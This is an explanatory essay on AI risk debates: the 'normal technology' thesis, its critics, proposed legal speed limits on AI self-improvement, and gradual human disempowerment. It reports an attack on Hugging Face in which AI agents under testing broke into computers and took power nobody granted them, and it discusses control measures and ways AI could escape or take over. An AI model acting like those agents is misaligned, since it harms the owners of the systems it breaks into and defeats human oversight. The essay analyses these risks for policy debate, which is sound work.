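In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind these calculations. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They think people can and should keep control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

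Narayanan and Kapoor argue on economic grounds that AI changes society only after companies have turned it into products and other organisations have learned to use them. Each stage has its own speed limits, which better AI doesn't remove by itself, so they expect the transformation to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion piece from September 2025, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

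In their argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on access, money and authority. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who fear superintelligence treat more capable models as more powerful almost by definition, so they focus on making sure the models have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the step from capability to power, because people and institutions can decide how much power to grant.

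*AI as Normal Technology* describes many tools for controlling AI, including audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers, and the rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the access it needs for its task. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, but they don't want people to approve every action. They think the approver would end up approving actions without scrutiny, or that a less safe product that didn't require approval would win the market.

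They also deny that biology limits human ability, arguing that people became powerful by using tools and that AI is another tool. In their guide, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people, helped by simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures' reply to the original essay, that there is no reason to think evolution made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they were comparing AI with people who have training, data and tools, not with an unaided brain. Both points can be right, because the available information may set the limit on forecasting. But even if the prediction is correct, AI could escape control by other means, such as breaking into computers.

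The guide makes stronger claims about safety than the essay does. It describes control without alignment (getting systems to have the aims people intend) as possible and not even particularly hard. It also argues that recursive self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. The guide said the field was "nowhere close" to self-improvement. If self-improvement includes AI speeding up the work on its successors, METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this assessment is out of date, though Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument doesn't depend on it.

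The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for them. They argue that risks arise when companies deploy AI, so people have time to act after it is developed. But in July the danger arose during testing, before OpenAI had released the model behind most of the attack. In fields like hacking, capability can also turn directly into power. The agents broke into computers and gained power that nobody had granted them.

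However, OpenAI had left out many of the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If better monitoring and tighter access would have stopped the attack, the case supports their claim that people can control AI without perfecting its aims. It doesn't show whether the same precautions would work against systems much better at evading them. Alexander disagrees with them on roughly this point, since he denies that control without alignment is enough.

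Other critics think the world will adopt AI faster than *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. dkalish argues that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will overcome many of the obstacles to adoption. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, and concludes that "normal" is the wrong word for this. The disagreement is partly about timing, but how fast customers adopt AI matters less for the risk of an accident inside an AI company.

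### Limits on pace

Amodei wants to make premise 4 false by slowing AI development enough for people to keep up, and so do Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could make further development conditional on adequate monitoring, or limit how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

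Amodei's September essay proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now that researchers can study capable agents, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

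On 30 November Amodei added five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the pace of the most advanced AI. NTV reports that under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training an advanced model before using it to make future models more capable. Safety research would be exempt. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

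The comparison fits Ord's analysis of generation time. If each model must help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait at most six, even if training takes no time. Either wait would rule out a finite-time singularity along that path. But the wait limits the number of generations, not the size of each gain, and a company could keep using its older models in the meantime. Chan and colleagues' limit on capability gains would also restrict their size, but regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game.

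Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. This allows up to 26 generations a year, so it hardly restricts a company whose training runs take months. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes much of the plan but doubts that the required tests and reports would have "teeth". He also says that AI companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised.

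ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled with Amodei's calls for a slowdown. Amodei dates the acceleration to about the summer, before his essay, so the finding isn't evidence that he broke a promise, though it does show how much a voluntary slowdown would have to overcome.

Governments may not agree to a slowdown in AI development. President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times* as calling the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In Das's *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who think they can control the speed of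 development are "just deluding themselves". But Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that their leaders want legislation on AI.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most advanced AI first. The AI researcher David Krueger told The Indian Express that regulation isn't enough and that the world needs an immediate, indefinite moratorium. A moratorium that every country obeyed would address Amodei's point about authoritarian states, but verification would matter even more than it does for a speed limit.

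### Losing control without a plot

Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have depended on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak, because they can refuse to take part.

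If AI does more of this work, people's influence shrinks. A general strike would no longer paralyse a country if its workers did only 3 per cent of the work. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need of prosperous citizens, and one with automated police doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse an order. People may still vote and own property, but they have less leverage if those in power ignore them.

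Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on political influence and win rules that favour more automation. AI-produced culture can make the result seem normal. A company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to a competitor that doesn't, so each can have good reasons to hand decisions to AI, even though this leaves everyone with less control.

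In a sudden loss of control, people notice or understand what is happening too late. In a gradual one, they might understand it for years and still be unable to agree on a response or stop it. Gradual loss requires AI that can replace most human work, but the systems don't need to share a goal, coordinate, or act too fast for people to respond. It also requires institutions to fail to protect people's influence over a long period, so it isn't necessarily more likely than a sudden takeover.

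In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says that a tool gives power to its user, but expects AI to "more and more absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous (summarised in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people decide how much power to hand over. But they also object to having people approve every action, because safer products can lose to less safe ones, and this is the kind of pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast change over decades, but gradual disempowerment could happen at that pace too.

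A speed limit would delay this outcome without removing the incentives behind it. Laws could address those incentives, for example by taxing AI companies to support citizens or by reserving some public offices for people. AI might help voters agree on these laws, and Chan and colleagues cite research in which it helped people find common ground. Governments would have to pass the laws while they still depended on the people who wanted such laws.
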